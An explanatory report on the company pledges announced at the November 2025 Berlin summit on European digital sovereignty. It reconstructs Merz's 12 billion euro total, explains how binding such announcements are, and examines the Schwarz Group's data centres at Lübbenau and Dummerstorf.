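# German and French company investments and partnerships announced at the Berlin digital sovereignty summit

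## The Berlin summit of November 2025 and what was promised beforehand

The Summit on European Digital Sovereignty took place in Berlin on 18 November 2025. The German and French digital ministries hosted it, and Chancellor Friedrich Merz and President Emmanuel Macron gave the main speeches. Its subject was digital sovereignty, the ability of a state, company or person to run and control its digital systems without depending on a supplier or government it cannot influence. German and French companies announced investments and partnerships at the summit, and Merz thanked companies for pledging more than 12 billion euros, according to the German Federal Government's *Starting signal for a more independent Europe*.

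The Berlin summit is easy to confuse with two later events. At the "Invest in Germany" summit in October 2026, the German government courted foreign investors, including Amazon and Nvidia. The Digitalgipfel in November 2026 was the government's own digital conference. The 12 billion does not include what companies promised at either event.

### How the summit came about

Germany and France announced the summit on 29 August 2025 at the Franco-German Council of Ministers, a regular joint meeting of the two cabinets. Earlier that week, President Donald Trump had threatened tariffs or restrictions on American semiconductor exports against governments that regulate and tax digital services, according to Agence Europe's *Emmanuel Macron and Friedrich Merz reject any foreign interference*. The hosts wanted the summit to mobilise European investment in strategic programmes and align national funds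 with EU ones, as Digital Watch noted in *Summit on European Digital Sovereignty*.

The summit took place at the Gasometer, a former gas holder on the EUREF campus, a business park in south-west Berlin. The day before, the German digital ministry (BMDS) wrote in *Summit for More Digital Sovereignty Starts in Berlin* (2025) that it expected over 1,000 guests and the digital ministers of 23 EU states. Two weeks after the summit, France and Germany reported to the other EU governments that more than 900 people had taken part and that nearly all member states had come, "often at ministerial level". The Council of the European Union circulated their note as *Summit on European Digital Sovereignty* (2025).

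The heads of many companies important to European computing spoke at the summit. The organisers' programme, *Summit on European Digital Sovereignty* (2025), lists Christian Klein of SAP, the German maker of business software, and Arthur Mensch of Mistral AI, the French developer of language models, on a panel about AI. Timotheus Höttges of Deutsche Telekom, Octave Klaba of the French cloud provider OVHcloud and Rolf Schumann of Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the German retail group Schwarz, discussed cloud computing, which lets customers rent computing power and storage. The programme, as it stood four days before the summit, had no item for signing agreements or presenting investments, but companies did both. Some expanded existing partnerships and others launched new projects, as Kerkmann and Bomke (2025) reported in *Europe's technology leaders organise against "Big Tech"*.

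### What the government let it be known in advance

Before the summit, German government sources spoke of several cooperation and investment announcements by German and French companies, including in computing infrastructure and quantum technology. The previews that can be dated with confidence are vaguer. The news agency AFP wrote only that it expected several announcements on new digital initiatives, in a text that Ammon News ran as *Merz, Macron to Push for European Digital 'Sovereignty'*. AFP must have written it on 17 or 18 November 2025, since it quotes the German digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, from "Monday" and places the summit on "Tuesday", and The Sun Malaysia (2025) had a version online on the 18th. Stored copies of summit reports sometimes carry a 2026 date, such as 31 May, which cannot be the date of the news.

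The forecast came from unnamed officials and did not commit any company to anything, but it does show that the German government knew of the announcements and wanted the public to expect them. BMDS also invited business representatives to exchange views on "current and planned investments" at the summit, so sums announced that day may include projects already under way and need checking before they are treated as new money. The fields the sources named call for the same caution. For example, quantum companies had exhibits outside the hall, but that does not mean anyone announced an investment in quantum technology.

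### Why the hosts wanted companies to come with money

Figures from Bitkom, the German digital industry association, supported the hosts' case. Bitkom and its French counterpart Numeum reported for the summit that 89 percent of German companies that import digital goods or services considered themselves dependent on those imports, and 51 percent "strongly dependent". Only 4 percent said they could survive permanently without them. The companies were assessing themselves, and Bitkom represents an industry that would gain from the investment it calls for, so the percentages are better evidence of worry than of technical dependence. A physical measure also supports the hosts' case. European data centres had a capacity of 16 gigawatts in 2024, compared with 48 in the United States and 38 in China, according to another Bitkom study cited in the AFP preview.

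Hallam and Jones (2025) reported in *Germany news*, the live coverage of the broadcaster DW, that Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate cloud computing, while much of the hardware, from semiconductors to laptop components, comes from China and other parts of Asia. They also reported that Merz told the audience politicians could not "regulate or subsidize digital sovereignty into existence" and would have to work it out with business, science and civil society. That approach needs companies to invest their own money, so the announcements probably mattered to him.

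Merz offered the companies more government orders. He said the federal administration would buy more digital products and services from Europe, and that the state should become an "anchor customer", a buyer with orders large and steady enough for a supplier to plan around. He told journalists that the state already played this role in defence and should do so elsewhere, according to heise online's *Sovereignty Summit*. Within three years the federal administration was to have "sovereign digital workplaces", meaning office software it can keep running in a crisis. Merz left open whether Microsoft Office would then have to go. He favoured joint purchasing across borders and did not reject "Buy European" clauses in public tenders, but said he did not want to exclude any supplier that follows the rules. Macron went further and wanted buyers to choose a European product wherever one exists.

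French and German officials had laid some groundwork for the anchor customer promise. The day before the summit, they held a High-Level Forum on Public Procurement, listed in BMDS's *Side-Events* (2025), to look for joint projects and common standards in IT procurement. But neither the German government's account of the summit nor heise online's gives a purchase volume for the promise. Apart from the three years given for the workplaces, which is a deadline of sorts, a supplier deciding whether to build a data centre had a statement of political will but no order.

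In their 2 December 2025 note to the other EU governments, France and Germany listed commitments on simpler rules, data protection, secure cloud standards and frontier AI, along with a joint task force. They did not mention the company investments or the 12 billion euros, and they did not assign any public body to follow them up.

At the time of the summit, the two governments had not yet agreed on what counts as sovereign, so a company could call its project a contribution to digital sovereignty without having to meet any agreed test. Their common definition came seven months later, on 17 June 2026, when BMDS published *Deutschland und Frankreich präsentieren gemeinsame Definition von digitaler Souveränität* (2026). One of its ownership criteria is that the provider's top holding company should have its headquarters in an EU state or, under certain conditions, in a trusted partner country.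 France and Germany describe the paper as legally non-binding, and it sets no conditions on what private companies buy and does not require any member state to invest.

### What an announcement binds a company to

Four kinds of announcement turn up at such events, and press releases often blur them.

An investment pledge is a company's public statement that it will spend a stated sum. It usually creates no legal duty, because the company makes the promise to the public, not to a contracting partner who could sue to enforce it. Stock-market law bars listed companies from publishing misleading information, but a company that honestly planned a data centre in November may still drop the plan in March. A pledge becomes firmer as the company signs contracts for land, a grid connection and chips. The first press release seldom mentions these contracts.

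A partnership is an agreement between companies to work together or to buy and sell. It can be anything from a supply contract with penalties for late delivery to an agreement to hold workshops, and it may not involve a stated sum, so readers can tell almost nothing from the label alone about how firmly either side is committed.

A letter of intent states that the parties want to explore or negotiate something, normally without obliging them to conclude a deal. Some clauses can still be binding, typically those on confidentiality or a period of exclusive talks. German and French law also require negotiating parties to deal fairly with each other, so a company that leads the other side on and then withdraws without good reason may owe damages. Under the French Civil Code, these damages do not include the profit the other side expected from the contract. Withdrawing from a letter of intent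 therefore usually costs a company little.

A framework agreement is a contract that sets the general terms, such as prices, liability and who decides what, under which the parties later place orders or start projects. It often leaves the quantity open, so a customer can have a valid agreement for years and order very little. Some agreements, however, require a minimum purchase.

SAP, Mistral AI and the French and German governments first set out what they intended to do in their joint project. Under the timetable BMDS published, they were to sign a "binding Framework Agreement" by mid-2026 that would settle governance, scope and financing. Until they signed it, they had no final agreement on who would pay for what. Other labels fit none of the four kinds. For example, SAP and the French cloud provider Bleu signed a declaration of assistance for crises, and only the text, not the title, can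 show what either company owes the other.

### Five questions for every announcement

A reader can get a long way with the same five questions each time:

1. Who commits?
2. To do what?
3. How much money, and over what period?
4. How binding is it?
5. Is it new?

The first question is not trivial, because a coalition or an initiative may announce a sum that only its members could spend, each by its own decision. The second question has to cover more than the building or the product. Critics in the AFP preview argued that Google's investments in Germany, and a joint AI project of Deutsche Telekom and the American chip maker Nvidia, had only highlighted Europe's dependence on American technology. A new data centre in Germany adds capacity in Europe, but if it runs on American chips and software, its operator still depends on the suppliers the summit was about.

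On the third point, an investment sum cannot be compared with others unless the period it covers is stated. One billion euros spent over two years means new construction, but spread over fifteen years it may be ordinary maintenance.

The last question is the hardest to answer, because companies invest every year even without a summit. At the separate "Invest in Germany" summit, for example, Amazon promised to invest 16 billion euros in Germany in the following year. Beckedahl (2026), in *Die Bundesregierung gibt digitale Souveränität auf*, objected that the company had already been spending nearly as much there annually. Beckedahl is a digital rights campaigner and a declared opponent of the government's course, but the objection can be tested against Amazon's past spending. If it holds, the pledge was true but changed very little.

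In an invented example set at a summit, Ulmer Antriebe, a German maker of electric motors, and Clairval, a French software start-up, announce a "strategic partnership worth up to 500 million euros" for a European industrial cloud.

Ulmer Antriebe plans to spend up to 500 million over the seven years from 2026 to 2032, or about 71 million a year if it spends the full amount. Clairval is the supplier and will receive part of the money. The plan covers licences for Clairval's software and a data centre with a connected load of 20 megawatts, the maximum electrical power the site can draw. The two companies have signed a letter of intent, and Ulmer Antriebe has also signed a contract to buy the land for 40 million euros. Ulmer Antriebe's press releases from the year before mention the same data centre, then at 300 million.

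At most €200 million of the €500 million is new. The €40 million for the land is firm but belongs to the older plan, and none of the new money is under contract yet. This doesn't make the announcement false, and Ulmer Antriebe may well build everything it has described. But Clairval has issued its own press release with the same €500 million in the headline, so an official who adds up the day's announcements from the press releases will count the money twice and get €1 billion.

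## What the 12 billion euro total contains

Merz put the total at more than 12 billion euros. AFP's *Merz, Macron vow to fight for European digital 'sovereignty'* (2025) reported that he gave the figure "without providing further details". The German Federal Government describes it only as money that companies pledged during the summit to invest "in Europe as a digital business location". This description does not specify which companies he meant, in which countries they would spend the money or over how many years.

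The description of the companies changed as others repeated the number. A later version of the AFP story, The Express Tribune's *Merz, Macron vow to fight for European digital 'sovereignty'*, attributes the pledges to "European companies". Digital Watch's *Europe ramps up bid for digital independence* attributes them to "European tech companies" and omits that the number came from Merz. Someone who reads only the last version will take the number for an established fact about an industry, although its only known basis is a remark by the chancellor.

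Neither government seems to have published a breakdown of the 12 billion euro total. The Chancellery's account and BMDS's page about the summit do not include one, and heise online's report on the evening press conference with Merz and Macron does not mention one. The Council of the European Union's note on the summit omits the total. Working out what the total contains requires adding up the sums that companies and their representatives disclosed.

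### Adding up the disclosed sums

Three sums that became public around the summit add up to almost exactly the 12 billion euros Merz named. The table is a reconstruction from these sums, not an official list.

| Who | Amount | Period given with the sum | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwarz Group, for a data centre | €11 billion | none | Kerkmann and Bomke |
| 18 AI partnerships | about €1 billion | none | AFP |
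| Nextcloud | €0.25 billion | five years | Kerkmann and Bomke |
| **Total if Nextcloud is separate** | **about €12.25 billion** | | |
| **Total if Nextcloud is part of the €1 billion** | **about €12 billion** | | |

The Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chains Lidl and Kaufland, is investing 11 billion euros in a data centre at Lübbenau, south-east of Berlin. The project began before the summit, but heise online's *European Digital Summit* lists the investment among the decisions announced in Berlin, and Merz's 12 billion euro total cannot be reached without it.

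The one billion figure comes from the EU AI Champions Initiative, a coalition of companies and investors led by the investment firm General Catalyst. AFP called it "an EU initiative", which could mislead readers because the coalition is not an EU body. The coalition benefits from a large number, and the reports do not show how it arrived at this one.

It is unclear whether that billion includes the plan from Nextcloud, a German maker of office and collaboration software. Kerkmann and Bomke describe the plan alongside several of the partnerships but do not say whether the initiative counted it. Merz's "more than 12 billion" fits slightly better if Nextcloud is separate, but "about one billion" could just as well mean 1.1 billion.

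The reconstruction is uncertain because the Chancellery may have counted pledges that companies disclosed only to the government. If the 11 billion is in the total, these pledges must come to less than a billion, since Merz would presumably have said 13 billion had the sum reached that figure. If the 11 billion is not in the total, other companies must have promised a similar amount without any of them telling the press, which is hard to believe.

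A few days before the summit, the German government celebrated a 5.5 billion euro investment by Google in German data centres, as the economist Aline Blankertz noted in *At the Sovereignty Summit, Europe Put Start-Ups on Stage* (2025). Merz evidently left it out of his total, which would otherwise have been over 17 billion euros. The omission makes sense at an event about depending less on American companies.

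### What remains without the Schwarz Group

The data centre of one German retailer, the Schwarz Group, makes up about 90 percent of the total if Nextcloud is separate, and about 92 percent if it is not. Merz presented the total as the pledges of "companies".

The data centre project had also started before the summit. Wildberger attended the groundbreaking ceremony for the 11-billion-euro centre outside Berlin on Monday, 17 November, according to an AFP report in the Daily Tribune (2025). A company needs a site, a design and at least some of its permits before it breaks ground, and these take time to get. The summit may have influenced the date of the ceremony, but it can hardly have been the reason for the investment.

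The 11 billion euros is very weak evidence that the summit brought new money into European computing, but it is the part of the total most likely to be spent, because construction has begun.

Without the data centre, between 1 and 1.25 billion euros remain, less than a quarter of what Google had pledged the week before. If the 18 partnerships are worth one billion together, they average about 56 million each, though a few large ones may account for most of that sum.

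None of the money can be traced to a French company. The Schwarz Group and Nextcloud are German, and the initiative did not split its billion euros by company or country. Among French companies, Mistral is in some of the partnerships, and Bleu signed a declaration of assistance with SAP, for which the reports give no sum. Even if French companies were paying for all 18 partnerships, they would account for only about 8 percent of the total. Their real share must be lower, since the German companies Siemens, Mercedes-Benz and Allianz are among the partners. In some of these deals, Mistral may be a supplier whose customers pay for its models.

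The money announced at the Franco-German summit was German, as far as anyone can trace it, although the Chancellery wrote of encouraging private investments by "German, French and European digital companies". French companies may have had less left to announce because Macron had held his own investment event nine months earlier.

### How such totals mislead

Pledge totals usually combine sums that aren't comparable, most often because they cover different periods. Nextcloud's 250 million euros cover five years, an average of 50 million a year, while the other two sums were announced without a period. Nobody can therefore work out from the 12 billion euro total how much companies will spend in any given year.

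Spending that was already planned is harder to identify. Nextcloud already invests "tens of millions of euros" a year in research and development, according to Kerkmann and Bomke. If that means 30 million, the company would have spent 150 million over five years anyway, and only 100 million of the 250 million pledged would be new. At 40 million a year, only 50 million would be new. Both calculations assume that the pledge includes the current budget, which the report does not specify.

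AFP describes the billion euros behind the partnerships as investments, as do Kerkmann and Bomke. In ordinary business language, a company invests when it buys something it will use for years, such as a building or a server. An insurer that pays a start-up for software to handle customers' calls is usually buying a service, and the fee is a running cost. The initiative may have counted such fees, the start-ups' own development budgets, or both. If it counted both, and the start-ups pay their developers out of the fees, it counted the same money twice.

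The same sum can also be counted in several totals. When the EU AI Champions Initiative started in February 2025, its members said that international investors had "earmarked" 150 billion euros for AI in Europe over five years. The next day, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen presented an EU plan for 200 billion. Fortune (2025) reported that the EU's funds were to "top up" the companies' pledges, so the 200 billion included the 150 billion announced the day before. The Commission was taking the first EU money from existing programmes. By November, the initiative said it had mobilised around 20 billion since its launch.

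The billion from Berlin may therefore be counted in the 20 billion, 150 billion and 200 billion euro totals, as well as in Merz's 12 billion. Adding all four totals gives 382 billion euros. If each of the initiative's totals is included in the next larger one, the four announcements come to about 211 billion, made up of the EU's 200 billion and the 11 billion for the data centre.

Totals also don't show where the money ends up. Blankertz expected a large part of Google's 5.5 billion to go into Nvidia chips. European companies may also spend heavily on these chips for the data centres they build, so part of the Schwarz Group's 11 billion may go to an American supplier too.

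*Europe races to close AI gap with the US* (Kaufmann, 2026), an article for the broadcaster DW, asks what 12 billion euros amounts to in AI, but that figure is Mistral's valuation, or what investors thought the company was worth, in September 2025. It is unrelated to the pledges in Berlin, and it is not money that anyone can spend. Mistral had raised about 1.7 billion euros. Bernhard Rohleder, the head of Bitkom, still told DW that "a great deal can be achieved with €12 billion", as if the valuation were available to spend.

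### Three larger totals

The 12 billion euro total is small compared with others that Macron and Merz have announced. The larger totals have the same defects, mostly to a greater degree.

| Announcement | Total | Period | Older money known to be inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macron, AI summit in Paris, February 2025 | €109 billion | "coming years" | €30 to 50 billion |
| "Made for Germany", July 2025 | over €630 billion | three years | some, amount not given |
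| Merz, Berlin summit, November 2025 | over €12 billion | none given | probably the €11 billion data centre |
| Merz, "Invest in Germany", October 2026 | about €230 billion | differs by company | some, amount not given |

According to Desmarais in *Here's what has been announced at the AI Action Summit*, Macron's 109 billion euros included a previously concluded deal with the United Arab Emirates for a data centre campus worth 30 to 50 billion. This means 28 to 46 percent of the total had already been agreed. The Canadian investment firm Brookfield promised another 20 billion. These two foreign sources account for 50 to 70 billion, so the French total is more varied than the Berlin one but much less informative about French companies.

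In July 2025, more than 60 large companies in the "Made for Germany" initiative announced over 630 billion euros of investment in the country for the following three years. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *German economy to receive over 630 billion euros in next three years* notes that the package included both existing pledges and fresh capital, without giving the proportions. The total does cover a stated period, so it averages about 210 billion euros a year.

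The "Made for Germany" total has since grown. In a speech on 20 April 2026, published as *Rede von Bundeskanzler Friedrich Merz* (2026), Merz thanked the initiative for more than 800 billion euros in investment commitments from well over 100 companies. The increase of 170 billion does not show that companies decided to invest that much more, because a company's existing plans are added to the total when it joins. Merz did not say how much of the increase came from new members. The total may also overlap with the Berlin summit announcements, since Siemens belongs to the initiative and took part in the AI partnerships.

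Merz announced around 230 billion euros in investment for the "Invest in Germany" summit of October 2026. According to the dpa report *Companies agree to invest 230 billion euros in Germany* (2026), this includes projects from the past. The sums also cover different periods. Amazon's more than 16 billion is for 2027 alone, while Brookfield's "several tens of billions" are spread over five years. Amazon's sum for that one year exceeds the total announced in Berlin in November 2025. Merz also mentioned investment projects by the Schwarz Group. The report doesn't name them, but if the data centre at Lübbenau is among them, Merz has counted the same 11 billion at two summits.

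The 230 billion includes the Amazon pledge that Beckedahl compared with the company's usual spending. In his own post, he called the pledge a "Mogelpackung", a deceptive package. He was more careful in the longer version he wrote with Joris Leander Kanowski, *Merz rollt Amazon und NVIDIA den roten Teppich aus* (Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, 2026). They ask how much of the sum is additional and how much is relabelled spending that Amazon had already planned, and they find the number in line with the trend of recent years.

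The difference between the versions matters because, if Amazon's spending has been rising, staying on the trend still means spending more than the year before. Neither text gives Amazon's past figures. Beckedahl and Kanowski also treat the money as operating costs, but dpa lists data centres, AI, satellite internet and logistics among its uses, and at least the data centres are investment in the ordinary sense. Their objection is stronger against the government than against Amazon, because a government that presents the whole sum as a summit success is claiming credit for spending that would probably have happened without the summit.

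The Schwarz Group would have built its 11 billion euro data centre without the Berlin summit, just as Amazon would have made its 16 billion euro investment. But the Schwarz Group is a European company, so its data centre might reduce dependence on non-European providers, while Amazon's investment would increase it.

### The case for announcing totals

There are still decent reasons to announce totals. Companies hesitate to invest in a market if they think they will be alone in it. A cloud provider wants customers before it builds, and customers want a provider that will still be there in ten years. If many companies state their plans on the same day, each has more reason to go ahead. Public promises are also harder to drop, because a chief executive who stood next to the chancellor will have to answer questions about an abandoned project.

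The events also give companies some leverage over the government. In his April speech to "Made for Germany", Merz gave thanks for the 800 billion euros, then admitted that the government had to improve conditions for business and was behind schedule. He repeated the aim of doubling the connected load of German data centres by 2030. Companies that promise large sums at such a meeting can expect something in return, and Merz might have found it easier to be vague if his audience had promised nothing.

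Even counting old projects is defensible if the purpose is to show how much investment is under way. Germans who hear mostly about American data centres may not know that a supermarket group is building its own for 11 billion euros, and a chancellor can reasonably tell them.

But most of these benefits come from the individual projects, not the total. A grid operator has to know where a data centre will stand and how much power it will draw. A competitor wants to know who is investing and in what. Digital Watch took the 12 billion euros as a sign of "strong private-sector commitment", but a list of the pledges would have shown that the commitment came almost entirely from one company. Such a list would need each company's name, the sum, the period and the date of the first announcement. Without it, nobody can check later whether the companies kept the promise of "more than 12 billion". The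 Schwarz Group's part is easier to follow because it is a single project with a known owner, price and site.

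## Computing infrastructure and quantum technology

The data centre that accounts for most of Merz's total is under construction in Lübbenau, a small town in the Spreewald region about 100 kilometres from Berlin. Its owner, Schwarz Digits, says the 11 billion euro project is the largest single investment in its history. Most of the known details come from the company's press release *Ground-breaking ceremony in Lübbenau* (2025), dated the day before the summit. The site covers 13 hectares and once held a power plant. The federal trade agency, GTAI, mistook it for a former coal mine in *Construction Underway on Huge German Data Center*.

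Schwarz Digits is building in two phases. It wants to finish the first, with three modules, by the end of 2027 and start with a connected load of about 200 megawatts. It gave no date for the second phase. The complete site should have six modules, each the size of four football fields, according to the AFP report *Germany hopes new data centre can help bring 'digital sovereignty'*, published by FOX 41 Yakima. Together they would cover about 17 hectares, more than the whole site, so the comparison presumably counts several floors. The data centre could eventually hold up to 100,000 GPUs (graphics processing units), the chips most used to train and run AI models.

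The 11 billion euros are Schwarz's "total investment volume" and presumably cover both phases. Only half the modules have a 2027 deadline, so Schwarz will probably spend part of the money after that.

Liquid cooling will carry heat away from the servers at up to 50 degrees Celsius. From 2028, this heat is to flow into the district heating network of Süll, the regional energy supplier, and warm homes in and around Lübbenau.

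### What was new on 17 November

Much of the plan was already public. Techzine's *Lidl's parent company set to build 200MW German datacenter* gives the same 13 hectares, a load of up to 200 megawatts and a start of operations by 2027. The article must predate the ceremony, because the cost was still unknown. The town was already hoping for the waste heat. On 11 July 2025, seven weeks before Germany and France announced the summit, the Schwarz Group formally proposed Lübbenau to the German government as the site of an AI gigafactory, the EU's name for a very large AI computing centre with public support. The proposal mentioned as many as 100,000 AI chips, according to Bluefield Research's *Schwarz AI Gigafactory Pushes German Sovereignty, Tests Water Limits* (2025).

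The 11 billion euro sum was probably the main news in November, although Schwarz may have named it earlier. Both earlier accounts give 200 megawatts as the upper limit of the power supply, but Schwarz Digits now called it the initial load. Either the company had enlarged its plan, or it had left the later expansion out of the earlier figures.

The stated purpose of the centre had also grown. Techzine had reported that the company needed the extra capacity to be prepared for outages, and that the centre would first of all house the data of Lidl and Kaufland. By the day of the ceremony, Rolf Schumann, co-head of Schwarz Digits, was calling Lübbenau "a central anchor point for Europe's digital sovereignty". The centre can serve both purposes, but the November press release gives no indication that the retailer had planned much of it for its own supermarkets.

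### Working through the numbers

The 11 billion euro budget works out to 55 million euros per megawatt for the initial 200 megawatts, or 110,000 euros per GPU slot at the later stage of 100,000 GPUs. The two figures therefore describe different stages of the site. If the load doubles to 400 megawatts on the same budget, the cost falls to 27.5 million euros per megawatt.

If the first 200 megawatts had to supply all 100,000 GPUs, each would have 2 kilowatts for the chip and its share of the other processors, the network and the cooling. Nvidia's strongest chips of 2025 draw roughly 1 to 1.4 kilowatts on their own. The supply might barely be enough for the GPUs, but it would leave very little for the ordinary servers that run tills and warehouses. Schwarz will therefore probably need more power or fewer GPUs.

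The first 200 megawatts would add 1.25 percent to Europe's 16 gigawatts of data centre capacity and about 8 percent to the 2.4 gigawatts that GTAI gives for Germany. Both percentages are approximate because a site's connected load is not always the same as the capacity counted in such statistics. According to Bitkom figures in the AFP report, the United States had ten times as much computing capacity in 2024 as Germany is expected to have in 2030, and companies there are building single data centres for more than a million GPUs. Barbara Engels of the Cologne Institute for Economic Research told AFP that Lübbenau was "a step in the right direction" but that Germany and Europe were still far behind.

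Schwarz Digits also advertises solar panels on the site that will generate up to 520,000 kilowatt-hours a year. At its full load of 200 megawatts, the data centre would use about 1.75 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so the panels would cover 0.03 percent of its consumption. Data centres seldom run at full load, but even at half load the share would be only 0.06 percent. Schwarz would therefore have to buy almost all the power it needs to keep its promise to run "entirely on green electricity during regular operation". Engels doubted whether Germany could produce enough renewable energy for data centres of this kind.

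### Whether the 11 billion includes the chips

Of Schwarz's 11 billion euros, about 2.5 billion are for construction and the remaining 8.5 billion are for "IT infrastructure", according to Baltic News' *Massive new data centre to be built in Germany*. The term normally covers servers, storage and network technology, and it is hard to see how a company could spend 8.5 billion euros on these at one site without buying GPUs. Spread over 100,000 GPU places, that is 85,000 euros each. A top GPU cost around 30,000 to 40,000 dollars in 2025, so this would cover the chip, its server and a good deal more. The 11 billion therefore almost certainly includes the chips, even though Schwarz did not list them separately.

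The split also affects how firm the pledge is, because a company has to finish a building to use it but can order chips in batches over many years. Schwarz could complete all six modules for about 2.5 billion euros, find too few customers and leave half the racks empty. Most of the announced money would then never be spent. The firm told reporters that it would receive no government funding. This is a point in the project's favour, since the company is risking its own money, but it also means no public authority could demand a grant back if Schwarz stopped after the first phase.

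### How STACKIT would sell the capacity

STACKIT, the group's cloud provider, will operate Lübbenau as its fifth data centre. The provider grew out of the group's IT department and became a separate company in September 2023, and its early outside customers included SAP and the football club Bayern Munich, Techzine reported.

A cloud customer can rent processors and storage for a week, or GPUs by the hour, but a company that trains a large model usually reserves hundreds or thousands of GPUs for months. STACKIT's customers in Lübbenau would be the Schwarz Group itself, other companies and the public sector. The group's own demand gives STACKIT a secure base. STACKIT advertises its stability with the line "because we always eat", meaning that supermarkets will keep bringing in money.

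If the buildings last 20 years and the equipment five, and the whole cost is spread over the 100,000 GPU places, depreciation is roughly 18,250 euros per place each year, with 1,250 for the building and 17,000 for the equipment. To recover this, STACKIT would need to charge about 2.08 euros per GPU per hour if customers rented every GPU around the clock, or about 3.47 euros if they rented them 60 percent of the time. Electricity, staff and interest would be additional costs.

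The whole site would lose about 1.8 billion euros in value a year. This estimate depends on assumed lifetimes, and it would fall to about 1.2 billion if the equipment lasted eight years. Schwarz Digits had revenue of 2.2 billion euros from all its activities in the financial year that ended in February 2026, according to *Milliardeninvestition*, a dpa report in Ostfriesen-Zeitung. Even at the lower figure, a fully equipped Lübbenau would need either a much larger cloud business or a parent company willing to carry losses for years. The Schwarz Group could afford such losses for a while, since its total revenue was 185.6 billion euros.

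### How independent the data centre would be

Digital minister Wildberger said at the ceremony that the site would become "the backbone of Germany's digital sovereignty". That claim is more justified for some parts of the data centre than for others.

Schwarz owns the site's buildings and will own the servers, so no foreign provider can lock Schwarz's customers out. Schwarz also has considerable control over the software, because STACKIT builds its cloud on open-source programs, whose code anyone may use and change. A supplier cannot withdraw the licence for such a program or sharply raise its price, although STACKIT needs enough skilled staff to maintain the code itself.

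Lübbenau differs from the data centres that Amazon, Microsoft and Google run in Germany because its owner is German. AFP named as an advantage that companies could work with their data without storing it in the United States, but storing data in Europe does not by itself keep it from US authorities. The CLOUD Act, an American law of 2018, lets them demand data from providers under American jurisdiction even when the servers are in Europe. They would find it much harder to obtain data from a German company this way, though they might still have some leverage over Lübbenau's owner, because the group also runs Lidl supermarkets in the United States.

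Schwarz has no such control over the chips. The reports on Lübbenau do not name a supplier, but anyone who wants 100,000 top GPUs has to buy from American designers, above all Nvidia, and most of these chips are made in Taiwan. Stan (2026) pointed out in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories' in a €30bn bid* that the chips for the EU's planned gigafactories will also still come from America. If most of the 8.5 billion euros for equipment goes into GPU servers, most of Germany's biggest investment in digital sovereignty will go to suppliers outside Europe.

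Schwarz's Lübbenau site depends on foreign chips, and the US government could plausibly stop exports of advanced chips to Germany, since Trump threatened restrictions on semiconductor exports in August 2025. If that happened, the GPUs already installed would keep working, and STACKIT's customers would notice no immediate change. But the operator would get no new chips or spare parts and probably no updates for the manufacturer's software, including security fixes. Within a few years the site would fall far behind its competitors. Its users would still have time to react, which matters a lot to a ministry or a hospital, whereas customers of an American cloud could lose access within a day if their provider had to obey a US government order.

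In an undated submission to the digital ministry, *Konsultation nationale Rechenzentrumsstrategie*, Schwarz Gruppe wrote that Germany and Europe depend critically on individual companies at some levels of the technology, such as chipsets for data centres. It proposes reducing dependence at every level, from chips to applications, with the state's help. It wants the state to become an anchor customer, for instance by giving purchase guarantees, and to invest alongside private companies in strategically important projects. It also wants the state to bring industry, research and start-ups together around a strategy for chips, software and AI.

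These requests fit the calculation above, since a purchase guarantee would secure buyers for some of STACKIT's GPU hours. They would also bring money to Schwarz, but none of them would produce a European GPU in the next few years. One proposal in the submission, a state "sovereignty certificate" for cloud services that also covers control over hardware, might be awkward for the company. STACKIT would pass easily if control means owning the machines, but if it means being able to replace their manufacturer, STACKIT and every other European provider that offers top GPUs would probably fail.

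Bernd Wagner, who runs the cloud business at Schwarz Digits, described a more modest aim in DW's *Germany's richest man takes on Big Tech* (2026). He said Germany and Europe should no longer be *entirely* dependent on American or Chinese technology. Lübbenau can contribute to that goal even with American chips.

### Construction and customers by December 2026

AFP reporters saw a few concrete columns and cranes on the site on the day of the groundbreaking ceremony, so construction had already begun. Nine months later, during a press tour on 18 August 2026, the shells of two modules were complete, according to a photo caption in Lausitzer Rundschau's *Rechenzentrum in Lübbenau* (2026). With two of the three shells up 16 months before the deadline, finishing by the end of 2027 looks achievable. However, a shell does not include the power supply, cooling or servers, and most of the money is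 for this equipment.

The plan for the waste heat has also become firmer. In November 2025, AFP reported only "potential plans". By August 2026, the parties had signed contracts for a joint district heating scheme, according to the Schwarz press release *Mecklenburg-Vorpommern und Unternehmen der Schwarz Gruppe schließen wegweisende Partnerschaft* (APA-OTS, 2026). This is one of the few parts of the project for which Schwarz has obligations to someone outside the group.

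Schwarz Digits is also winning customers. DW lists the Dutch government, several German ministries and the German Football Association among its clients and partners. None of them has to use Lübbenau, and the list gives no contract values. Schwarz Digits' revenue grew by 16 percent in the last financial year, largely because of demand for cloud services, Ostfriesen-Zeitung reported. Amazon's cloud business had revenue of 135 billion dollars, more than fifty times Schwarz Digits' total revenue. Growing at 16 percent a year, Schwarz Digits would take about 27 years to reach that size, assuming Amazon's cloud revenue stayed the same.

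### A second site near Rostock

On 27 August 2026, the Schwarz Group announced another large data centre in Dummerstorf, near Rostock on the Baltic coast. Gerd Chrzanowski, the head of the group, presented it with Manuela Schwesig, the premier of Mecklenburg-Vorpommern. He said digital sovereignty comes from action, not from appeals or speeches. The project is at a much earlier stage than the one in Lübbenau.

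| | Lübbenau | Dummerstorf |
|---|---|---|
| Announced sum | €11 billion | up to €5.6 billion |
| Power | about 200 MW at first | 240 MW by 2033 |
| Sum per megawatt | €55 million | about €23 million |
| Possible expansion | up to 100,000 GPUs, no date | 1,000 MW by 2045 |
| Public subsidy | none, according to the company | up to €120 million from the state |
| Waste heat | contracts signed | letter of intent with the Rostock utility |
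| Stage in August 2026 | two shells complete | site in prospect, permits outstanding |

Dummerstorf would have more power than the first phase of Lübbenau for about half the money, probably because it would use a smaller share of GPUs. Schwarz has not yet decided on the mix of cloud and AI chips, but it wants to use the capacity for its own needs first, such as orders, payments and customer loyalty programmes. Ordinary servers for such tasks cost much less per megawatt than GPUs. If construction cost as much per megawatt as in Lübbenau, it would take about 3 billion of the 5.6 billion euros and leave 2.6 billion for equipment. Chrzanowski also spoke of a possible investment of more than 10 billion euros, which presumably refers to the expansion up to 2045. That figure is much less certain because the expansion would run over 19 years.

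The Lübbenau and Dummerstorf sites may be intended as a pair, so that each could take over if a flood or power failure hit the other. This would match the reason Schwarz originally gave for building in Lübbenau. The sites are about 265 kilometres apart, and in its submission to the ministry Schwarz mentions a distance of 250 kilometres between data centre clusters, citing rules of the federal cybersecurity office (BSI).

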